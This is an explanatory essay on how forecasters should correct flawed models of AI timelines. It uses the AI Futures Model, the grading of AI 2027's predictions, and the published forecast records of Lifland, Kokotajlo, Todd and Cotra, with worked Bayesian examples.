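Well before the milestone arrives, a forecaster often has good reason to think her model is wrong. The benchmarks it relies on may overstate AI's abilities, as Naam argues, or the model may leave out something that slows research. How she should correct the forecast depends on what is wrong with the model.

### Parameters, mechanisms and structure

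A model can have wrong parameter values, such as a doubling time of five months when the true one is four. It can omit a mechanism, such as a shortage of training data. Its structure can also be wrong, so that its equations relate the quantities incorrectly whatever parameter values are chosen. A missing mechanism often makes the structure wrong too, so these last two categories overlap.

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* had all these kinds of faults. With median parameters and superexponential growth, it predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive in January 2027. The AI Futures Model, which replaced it in December 2025, predicted December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year difference.

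| Change | Delay | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year | parameters |
| Slower growth of computing power and staff | about 1 year | inputs |
| Computing power for experiments now limits research | about 1 year | missing mechanism |
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | about 2 years | mostly structure |

Only about 0.6 years of this correction came from new measurements, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old parameters implied. A forecaster who had kept the old model and conditioned it on those measurements would have made roughly an eighth of the correction.

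Part of the two-year item was an assumption the modelers had made without noticing. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled research effort, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. But if improvements get harder to find, the growth rate doubles at first and then falls back towards its old level. Lowering AI's contribution in the old model would have slowed growth, but would not have made it fall back over time.

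Fixing real mistakes doesn't always make a forecast more accurate, because mistakes can cancel out. Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's November 2026 figures put AI's acceleration of its own development five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The largest of the December 2025 corrections to the model had weakened early acceleration. If METR's figures are right, the old model's excessive speed-up was compensating for something else the model lacked, and the correction removed that compensation.

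### How a parameter absorbs an error

Conditioning works well when the bias comes from a wrong parameter value, because runs with bad values get less weight. When the bias comes from something else, conditioning still changes the parameters, because it can't change anything else.

Suppose AI normally gains 10 points a year on some index, and a new training method adds a one-off 6 points in 2026. A forecaster's model has a constant yearly gain, which she estimates from the data, and no term for one-off jumps. She sees a gain of 16 points in 2026 and sets the yearly gain to 16, so her model fits that year perfectly. If the milestone is another 48 points away, the model predicts that reaching it will take three years, but it will actually take almost five.

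She would not notice the problem from the fit to 2026. She would notice it only as more years of data came in, because her estimate of the yearly gain would fall to 13 after two years and to 12 after three. If a model treats a parameter as constant but the estimate of it drifts steadily as data arrive, that is a common sign that the model is missing something.

A model's errors most easily distort the parameters that the data barely constrain. One such parameter in the AI Futures Model is d, which sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. If a burst of spending on reinforcement learning sped up the trend after 2024, a forecaster whose model omits it can match the data by lowering d. She would then forecast that growth will keep accelerating, although the burst should fade.

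### Model discrepancy

Statisticians deal with this by giving the model's error a term of its own. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan set out the standard treatment in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). In simplified form,

observation = model output + discrepancy + measurement error

where the model output is what the model gives with its best parameter values. The discrepancy is the gap between that output and reality. It would remain even if the measurements were perfect.

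The forecaster has to make some assumptions about the discrepancy before she sees the data, because a surprising observation could mean that either the parameters or the model itself is wrong, and the observation alone often can't show which. She might base these assumptions on the record of similar models, mechanisms she knows are missing, or faults that experts have found in the model.

Suppose a model puts a milestone 3 years away, with a standard deviation of 1 year. Similar models have given dates that were 0.8 years too late on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 years around that average. The corrected forecast is

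mean = 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 years

standard deviation = √(1² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.6 years

The correction therefore moves the forecast earlier and widens it. With bell-shaped distributions, the 80% range changes from 1.7–4.3 years to 0.2–4.2 years. The upper end hardly moves because the widening almost offsets the shift.

The corrected curve also puts 8% probability on past dates, which are impossible if the milestone has not yet arrived. Removing that 8% and rescaling the rest gives a median of about 2.4 years. The chance of arrival within a year is then 15%, compared with 2% in the raw model output. The chance of waiting more than five years also rises, from 2% to 4%, even though the correction moved the forecast earlier.

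This calculation assumes that the 1.2 years is error beyond the uncertainty those earlier models already included. If it is the total error of their central forecasts, adding the model's own 1 year counts parameter uncertainty twice, and the corrected standard deviation should be about 1.2 years.

The average of 0.8 years is also less reliable than it looks. If it came from five models with independent errors, its standard error would be about 0.54 years, so the true bias could be zero. A forecaster who initially expected no bias, give or take half a year, should shift her date by less than 0.4 years instead of 0.8. Her standard deviation would still be about 1.6 years. A short track record supports widening a forecast much more strongly than moving it in a particular direction.

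A discrepancy term also changes how a forecaster should respond to a surprise. Before the forecaster in the earlier example saw METR's uncertain reading of 1.7x, her model put AI's current acceleration at around 1.25x, with a 4% chance of 1.7x or more. Suppose she now allows that the model could be off by a factor of 1.35 in either direction (one standard deviation).

| Treatment of the 1.7x reading | Best estimate of the true acceleration | Chance that it is at least 1.7x |
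|---|---|---|
| Reading uncertain, model structure trusted | just under 1.4x | 7% |
| Reading uncertain, model may be off by 1.35x | 1.5x | 29% |
| Reading taken as exact, as in filtering | 1.7x | 100% |

In the middle row, she should attribute only about a quarter of the revision to wrong parameters and the rest to the model's discrepancy. Her parameters then imply an acceleration of 1.3x, and the rest comes from something outside the model. To forecast next year, she has to judge whether that outside effect will grow, stay constant or fade. If she filters on 1.7x instead, she avoids that judgement because she assigns the whole surprise to the parameters, and the surviving runs project it forward.

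### Raw output beside a final forecast

Few timelines forecasters write down a discrepancy term. Forecasters more commonly publish the raw model output next to an all-things-considered forecast, which is their final view after allowing for what the model leaves out or gets wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo both did this in December 2025, each starting from the same model with his own parameters.

| Forecast | Raw output | All things considered |
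|---|---|---|
| Lifland: median for the Automated Coder (AC) | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Lifland: 90th percentile for the AC | 2062 | 2085 |
| Lifland: superintelligence within a year of the AC | 26% | 30% |
| Lifland: superintelligence within three years of the AC | 43% | 60% |
| Kokotajlo: median for the AC | 2029 | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo: median for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 2030 | 2031 |

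Lifland gave two main reasons for his later date. The model might have undiscovered limitations and mistakes, and it treated progress in training data as proportional to progress in algorithms, even though good data might run short. He allowed for unknown mistakes because of his experience with the *AI 2027* model, which had given December 2028 for the superhuman coder. His own median had been 2030, and by late 2025 he thought that looked closer to right. He made a smaller allowance this time because he and his colleagues had tested the new model more thoroughly.

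He adjusted the period after the AC in the opposite direction, making it shorter. The model leaves out AI's effect on the design and production of hardware, which could matter within a few years. It also leaves out the chance that companies with vast amounts of AI labour would switch to research that needs less computing power. He expected unknown mistakes to make that period slower than the model suggested, but thought these omissions mattered more.

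Kokotajlo's intuition was that the AC was at most five years away and would probably come sooner than the model suggested. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model, but he delayed the whole forecast by a year. He did this partly to err on the side of caution and partly because he expected growth in time horizons to slow as reinforcement learning took up more of the training budget. He also widened the forecast at both ends, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no artificial general intelligence by 2050.

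Lifland's allowance for missing data is a claim about the world that others can examine. An appeal to caution is harder to assess because the cautious date is later for someone afraid of looking foolish but earlier for someone preparing for dangerous AI. The consequences of being wrong in either direction should affect what people do about a forecast, but adjusting the probabilities for them makes the forecast harder for others to use.

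Kokotajlo also had private information that pointed to earlier dates. He planned to revisit his forecast within about three months and expected to move it earlier. A forecaster who expects new evidence to raise a probability on average should raise it now. He may have had a reason to wait, such as a small chance of a large revision in the other direction, but otherwise his published forecast did not include everything he knew. In April 2026 he moved his median earlier by more than a year.

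In December 2025, both men moved their AC dates later, but evidence from the next eleven months mostly supported earlier dates. Lifland based his correction on a single earlier model whose forecasts had seemed too early, and one model is very little evidence for estimating a bias.

### Repairing or combining models

Forecasters can also change the model itself, most simply by adjusting its parameters. In April 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo both shortened their estimated doubling times for METR's horizons. AI Futures Project attributes this to METR's new task suite, new models that continued the faster trend, and further analysis of the older data. These are good reasons to change the doubling time, because each bears directly on how fast horizons are growing.

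Adding a mechanism can have a larger effect. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, estimated when companies would have enough computing power to train an AI that matches people. Tom Davidson later corrected an omission in the model by adding a term for AI that helps to improve AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The corrected model still needed large changes to its parameters and inputs, because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected. With the newer data, it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

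A forecaster who can't decide which structure is right can give each of several models a weight. Cotra did this within her report. She did not know how much computation it would take to train human-level AI, so she made five guesses, including one based on the computing capacity of the human brain, and combined them in a weighted average, as Astral Codex Ten describes. Epoch AI did the same with whole forecasts in a 2023 literature review, weighting each by how much its staff trusted it. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues conceded that using time horizons to set the requirement for an AC had "huge weaknesses", and they added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives.

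Weighting can make a vague adjustment explicit. In December 2025 Kokotajlo found that replacing superexponential growth of time horizons with exponential growth moved his AC date from 2029 to 2034, with his other parameters unchanged. If we treat those dates as averages, giving the exponential version a weight of 20% moves the combined date one year later. Kokotajlo chose the same shift by judgement, but with an explicit weight, a critic could dispute the 20%. The choice of structure also adds uncertainty to the combined forecast, because the difference between the two versions alone contributes a standard deviation of two years.

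The weights can then change with the evidence. Suppose the superexponential version had given a 4% chance to the acceleration METR found, and the exponential version 1%. The weight on the superexponential version should then rise from 80% to 94%. But both versions gave the acceleration a low probability. The 94% only reflects how the superexponential version compares with another poor model, and changing the weights cannot correct a fault that all the models share.

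### The diagnosis of November 2026

After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues filtered the existing model on the 1.7x figure and looked for the reason it had failed. They considered changes to both the parameters and the model itself, and had not settled which was at fault. They describe the analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. The first of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by AI that is close to the level of an Automated Coder.

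The expected date of SAR depends heavily on why the model was wrong. If AI just short of an AC speeds up research much more than the model allowed, some of the acceleration that the model attributed to the AC has already happened, and the 1.7x speedup is weak evidence about whether AI can choose good experiments. If the model instead underestimated AI's research taste, SAR is close. The filtered runs mostly reflect this second case, because in the median run AI already had the taste of a typical researcher in September. A forecaster who favors the first explanation should expect SAR later than the filtered median of February 2027.

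The authors' final forecasts are less extreme than that median. The authors all think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their simpler extrapolations support a date later in 2027 or just after it. METR's report was their largest single source of evidence, but they also drew on many others. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Lifland says his median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027.

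They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. An author who gives TED-AI 65% should give SAR at least 65%. One who gives TED-AI 35% might still give SAR 60%, which implies a 58% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 if SAR did. So the authors could agree closely about SAR and still disagree about how quickly AI would go from automating research to automating everything else.

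They published the post quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warn that the modeling may contain errors. They think it very unlikely that any errors would undermine the main conclusions. They say they don't understand what went wrong, so their confidence has to rest on METR's measurement and on the number of simple methods that give similar dates, but those methods share much of their evidence.

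### Mowshowitz's dissent

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the evidence points to earlier dates but puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. On thezvi, he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline scenario instead of one possibility. He asks whether they should be so sensitive to the exact points on one chart of Anthropic's progress.

He made only minor changes to his own forecast, as he explains on thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). The companies had been reporting much the same thing for months, and he had already revised his forecast. He thinks many of the large revisions were people catching up. He accepts that this explains part of the movement, but in *AI #194*, also on thezvi, he still says there has been "too much updating".

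His position is consistent with the size of the forecasting errors. Someone who had given a large acceleration a 30% chance can make an ordinary update on METR's report without concluding that her model of AI is broken. But someone who had given it under 4% has to work out what went wrong with her model while also revising her forecast, and she may overcorrect. An author at 60% and Mowshowitz at 45% would now differ by a factor of only 1.8 in their odds, much less than either differs from the group's August forecast.

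Naam would correct the forecasts in the opposite direction. He argues that workplace data from OpenAI and Google should replace benchmark extrapolations, and that forecasters should now become "AI empiricists". But METR's study is also evidence from inside a company, so an empiricist still has to weigh slow progress on messy tasks at OpenAI against fast overall progress at Anthropic.

### Whether judgement should override a model

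Titotal, whose critique of the *AI 2027* model prompted several corrections, objects to relying on such models at all. In a passage that AI Futures Project quotes, titotal asks for "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation with existing data" before anyone bases decisions on a model's predictions, and finds that the *AI 2027* model had neither. On this view, adjusting the model's output by judgement can't make up for that lack, because the adjustment is an opinion that hasn't been validated either.

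Titotal also declined to offer a replacement, arguing that any alternative would be shaky too and that turning loose beliefs into exact yearly forecasts would make people overconfident. Titotal instead advised choosing plans that work under extreme uncertainty and avoiding actions that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong.

The modelers replied that they had never asked anyone to trust the model completely and that they used other evidence themselves. They argued that people will form views about AI timelines anyway, and that a model makes the reasoning behind those views explicit enough for others to criticize. Kokotajlo doesn't trust the December 2025 model much on timelines, and trusts it even less on what happens after the AC, but he defends it because he trusts no other single method more.

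This is a good argument for building the model, but a weaker one for trusting the date it produces. Titotal's own critique supports building it, since nobody could have found a bug in a forecast based only on intuition. But the best available model can still be too poor to justify choosing between 2029 and 2032. To be the least bad method, it must also outperform simpler ones, such as extending a straight line on METR's chart, and a more detailed model can do worse than that if its extra parameters are mostly guesses.

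Refusing to forecast also has drawbacks. Someone who decides whether to spend five years training as an AI safety researcher, or whether to support a law that takes effect in 2029, is relying on some view of timelines even if she never states it. Robust plans help, but no plan is equally good for every date. Mowshowitz, who expects much faster progress than titotal does, similarly advises against any plan that fails if superintelligence arrives in 2027 or fails if it doesn't.

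More seriously, judgemental adjustment can protect a forecaster from ever being proved wrong. Suppose a model gives 2028 and its author adjusts the date to 2031. She can then claim success if the milestone arrives in either year, by crediting the model for 2028 or her judgement for 2031. After a surprise, she can change one of the model's dozens of parameters and say that it now fits. Since many different changes could match a single new observation, a match is no evidence that she has found the fault.

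The AI Futures Project has avoided the worst of this. It put dated forecasts online, so its August model made a definite prediction about November, and the project itself reported that the prediction had failed. Lifland also gave two AC dates in December 2025, so if an AC arrives in 2027 or 2028, anyone will be able to see that his adjustment made the forecast worse.

### Commitments made in advance

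A forecaster can limit her freedom in correcting a model by stating beforehand what would change her mind. Kokotajlo partly did this in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. He would count it as evidence for earlier dates if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and as evidence for later dates if it doubled or grew less. He also wrote that a reliable trend in coding uplift would lead him to re-estimate his parameters and perhaps rebuild the model around it. The group added a method based on coding uplift eight months later, so readers could see that it had not invented the method to defend a forecast.

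However, he said which way his median would move but not by how much. If he had written that fourfold growth would move it six months earlier, readers could also have checked whether he later moved it too far. Adjustments to the raw output should be similarly specific. Later evidence could refute "one year later, because I expect growth in reinforcement learning to slow by mid-2027", but not "one year later, to be cautious".

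Scoring the raw and adjusted forecasts separately would show whether the adjustments help. Milestones such as SAR arrive too rarely for this, so the forecaster should also record both versions for quantities she can check every few months, such as the next time horizon or the next estimate of AI's acceleration. If the raw output gives an outcome 4% and her adjusted forecast gives it 10%, and the outcome occurs, that result favours the adjusted version by a factor of 2.5. One such result is weak evidence, but a dozen would begin to show whether her judgement improves on the model's forecasts.

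After a failure, she can also keep running the old model unchanged alongside the repaired one. The repaired model has to match the observation that prompted the repair, so only later observations can test it. In the AI Futures Model, she could attribute the failure to near-AC coding or to research taste, and either repair could reproduce 1.7x in November 2026. The two repairs should give different predictions for the following months, for example about how soon AI starts choosing experiments that experienced researchers would have chosen.

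Mowshowitz expects critics to declare the forecasters discredited if 2027 passes without a transformation. He thinks they should lose some credibility, about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016, would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won. Bayes' rule gives a similar answer. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives SAR in 2027 a 60% chance while the other gives it 10%. If nobody slows development and SAR does not arrive, she should lower her trust in the first from 50% to 31%. If three independent forecasts fail in the same way, her trust should fall to 8%.

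## What past forecast errors can teach

A forecaster who finds that AI repeatedly advances faster than she predicted can predict faster progress in her next forecast. She needs an estimate of her average error, some reason to think it will persist, and a rule for how much of it to correct for.

Errors about speed are easiest to compare as ratios. If horizons doubled three times in a year for which she forecast two doublings, her ratio is 1.5. Say she has eight such ratios, which average 1.5 and typically stray from their long-run average by a factor of 1.65. On a logarithmic scale, the share of the average error that she should apply is

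share = τ² / (τ² + v)

where τ is the size of lasting bias she thought plausible before checking her record, and v is the variance of her average error. If τ corresponds to a factor of 1.35, and the eight errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 because they all concern the same year, the share is 39%. A milestone she had put six years away is then about five years away. Applying the whole error would have made it four.

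Her range should also be wide. With errors of this size, the 80% range around five years runs from about two and a half years to ten. She should also compare her older errors with her recent ones. If she has already changed her method in response to the older errors, adjusting by the average of all her errors would correct for the older ones twice.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has checked its own scenario in this way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and gives each a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1x means reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5x means it is moving half as fast. For example, the scenario put valuations at $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so the pace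 was about a third.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Time horizons were growing at 1.04x the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66x that of the scenario website's faulty curve, which titotal had criticised.

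Overall, they put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure comes from averaging over categories of prediction, which gave 58% to 66%. Taking the predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider this method a worse indicator. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging.

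The blog Second Thoughts objects that such an average mixes very different things. AI's speed-up of software research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction, but this doesn't address research, which matters most because the scenario's later events all follow from AI speeding up its own development. However, the research score was low partly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, which put actual progress behind the scenario from the start.

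### From a multiplier to a date

To turn a multiplier into a date, one stretches the scenario's calendar:

real date = start date + (scenario date − start date) / pace

The start date is April 2025, when the group published the scenario. In the scenario, the takeoff (the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence) lasts all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
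|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | late 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The method of averaging alone therefore moves the start by 11 months and the end by 18. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted the 65% dates using the AI Futures Model and got a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

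Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the scenario as a fast case, at roughly the 80th percentile, so a pace below 1x doesn't show that its authors had forecast too early. The post puts Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion at 2028 when the scenario came out. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would begin before 2028 and end after it, so on this evidence his median was about right.

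### Why the multiplier won't stay constant

Dividing by a constant pace multiplier assumes that actual progress follows the scenario's curve, stretched evenly over time. But the multiplier is an average since April 2025, so it understates the current pace if progress is speeding up relative to the scenario.

The two gradings suggest that the pace rose. At 65%, the nine months to the end of 2025 covered 5.9 months of the scenario. At 75%, the 15 months to July 2026 covered 11.3. The first half of 2026 therefore covered 5.4 months of the scenario in six months, a pace of 90%. If the pace from July onward is 90% instead of 75%, the takeoff begins around the end of May 2027 instead of in August, and ends five months sooner. This calculation is rough because the second grading leaves out some expired predictions that the first included, which may account for part of the rise.

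Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that by November reality was five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. That means it had covered 24 scenario months in 19, a pace of about 1.26x, although the related measure of research speed-up had scored 17% in the first grading. A forecaster relying on an average of many measures would have had little warning of this change, whether it came from a real surge or better measurement.

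### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January, Cotra forecast that AI would reach a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, in March, she withdrew that forecast as too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. Elsewhere, agents had written a C compiler and a browser from very exact specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months. Her reasons did not depend on METR's noisy estimate of a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. With ten months left in the year, she found it implausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of it. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then, if it could still be measured.

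The roughly 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra already match the 80th percentile of her January forecast. That is ordinary for a single forecast, since one result in five should land above the 80th percentile. But she had underestimated progress before, as she acknowledges with the "(again)" in her title, which makes the error worth correcting.

Her second guess may turn out too high. A horizon of 100 hours is 1.3 doublings from September's 40 hours, so at the reported 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach it in late January 2027. An unreleased model may already be further along. Still, someone who has just seen a large jump can easily extrapolate from it.

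### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of outcomes. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events) and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so some of the forecasts he scored are his own.

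| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
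| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so most of them missed by more than he did. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. But most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

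If the panel answered the time-horizon question when Todd joined, AI progressed as far in eight months as they expected it to in 16, which is twice the pace they forecast. Over much the same period, progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted, so a forecaster can't use a correction based on someone else's forecast.

The biggest forecast error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem on par with a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, though mathematicians could take years to validate the proof. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027.

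Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though just slightly in Todd's view. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. For longer forecasts, it matters greatly whether one adds up to 12 months or multiplies by up to three. A leader's "three years" would mean at most four years in the first case and at most nine in the second. Errors on six-month claims can't show which version is right.

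Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misread low benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects another two points after seeing the first rise will be far too low. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards, so adding his average error from early 2025 to his latest forecasts would probably make them too high.

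### Kokotajlo's medians

Daniel Kokotajlo has published enough forecasts for others to study how he revises them. He has changed the milestones he forecasts, so not all of his medians can be compared.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder (AC) | 2030 |
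| December 2025 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 2031 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | SAR | around the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR | some time in 2027 |

He moved his forecast later twice, then earlier three times. The December entry counts as a move later because he now put even the AC, which comes at the start of the intelligence explosion, in 2030. By February 2026 his forecast for the AC was back at 2029, and AI Futures Project gives late 2029 as the starting point for April's revision.

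His August median for the AC and his November median for the SAR both fall in 2027, but they are not directly comparable because the milestones differ. His SAR forecast moved earlier by about a year in three months, and by about four years since December. His August range for the AC, from January 2027 at the 10th percentile to April 2030 at the 90th, was much narrower than Lifland's, which ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

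### Revisions one could have predicted

Bayes' rule lets us test a forecaster's record before any milestone arrives. Her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. For example, she might give the AC a 40% chance of arriving before 2030 and think next year's data are equally likely to be good or bad. If good data would raise her probability to 55%, bad data must lower it to 25%.

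The rule applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed date, but not to medians, which can drift predictably even when the forecaster has made no mistake. If a milestone has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median is always 6.6 years away until it arrives. Each year without an arrival moves the median date a year later, and a forecaster could predict that shift with 90% confidence. The probability of arrival by the original median date doesn't drift predictably. After one year it has either fallen from 50% to 44% or, if the milestone has arrived, risen to 100%, and the average weighted by the chance of each outcome is still 50%.

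Some drift towards later dates is therefore normal, though the passage of time explains only a small part of Kokotajlo's move from 2028 to 2030. The pattern of directions in his revisions proves little, because five tosses of a fair coin switch between heads and tails at most once in 31% of cases. In December, Kokotajlo said he expected to move his forecast earlier, which is better evidence of a predictable revision than the sequence of medians.

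The size of a forecaster's revisions provides a second check. If she gives an event probability p, then p × (1 − p) measures her uncertainty, and the squares of her revisions should add up, on average, to the fall in that uncertainty. If she starts at 50%, they should add up to an average of 0.25 by the time she learns the answer. A forecaster whose total is regularly much higher is overreacting to news or was too confident to begin with. Checking this requires dated probabilities for dozens of questions, so a list of medians isn't enough.

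### Mowshowitz's charge

The same test applies to Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that people who revised their forecasts heavily in November 2026 were making up for earlier mistakes.

A large revision does not by itself prove that the original forecast was a mistake. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives events a 4% chance will see about one in 25 of them happen, and will have to change her mind a good deal each time. The revision reveals a mistake only if evidence available when she made the forecast already pointed in the direction of the revision.

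In April, AI Futures Project noted that company researchers it respected expected automated AI research sooner than it did, and were "doubling down". It gave their claims little weight because many other researchers expected automated research later. If Todd is right that company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic, their claims deserved more weight. Anthropic's figure of at least 1.5x in September was another public sign, and anyone who believed it could have predicted the direction of the November revision.

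But an interested party had published that figure, and METR's investigators were the first outsiders to examine the evidence behind it at length. They hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, so their confirmation was new information that justified some revision even by people who had read every company report. The AI Futures Project's previous forecast dates from August, before the 1.5x figure, so we can't tell from its published record whether the group was slow to react in the autumn. Readers would need Mowshowitz's dated probabilities to check that he reacted sooner.

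### How far the record carries

These records contain fewer independent outcomes than they seem to. Todd counts three of his panel forecasts as within his intervals and two as misses, both of which predicted progress that was too slow. Even if these were 80% intervals and the outcomes were independent, an unbiased forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. But the outcomes are not independent, because nearly all of them depended on whether the faster trend since 2024 would last.

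Large errors also attract more attention than small ones. A median forecast of 2054 for something that seems to have happened in 2026 is memorable, but a fair assessment of that survey would score all its questions. Some forecasters have overestimated progress. In a survey about 2025 that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the best result was 81%. But they underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by about a factor of two.

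The direction of the error can depend on the kind of task. Greenblatt expected time horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's suite. Redwood Research now puts the ratio at around 20, which makes his figure an underestimate. Naam finds the opposite error, an overestimate, on research tasks inside OpenAI. Adjusting a forecast for those research tasks to correct the error seen on software tasks would therefore make it worse.

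Forecasts of distant milestones depend on both benchmark progress and reliability on real projects. Suppose a forecaster expects benchmarks to reach the level she requires for the AC in two years, and AI to become as reliable on real projects two years after that. In the past, benchmarks have risen 1.3 times as fast as she forecast. Correcting the first two years for this error moves the AC from 4 years away to 3.5. Correcting all four years would give 3.1, but she has no past errors to learn from for the last two, since nobody has yet seen an AI go from that benchmark level to that reliability on real projects.
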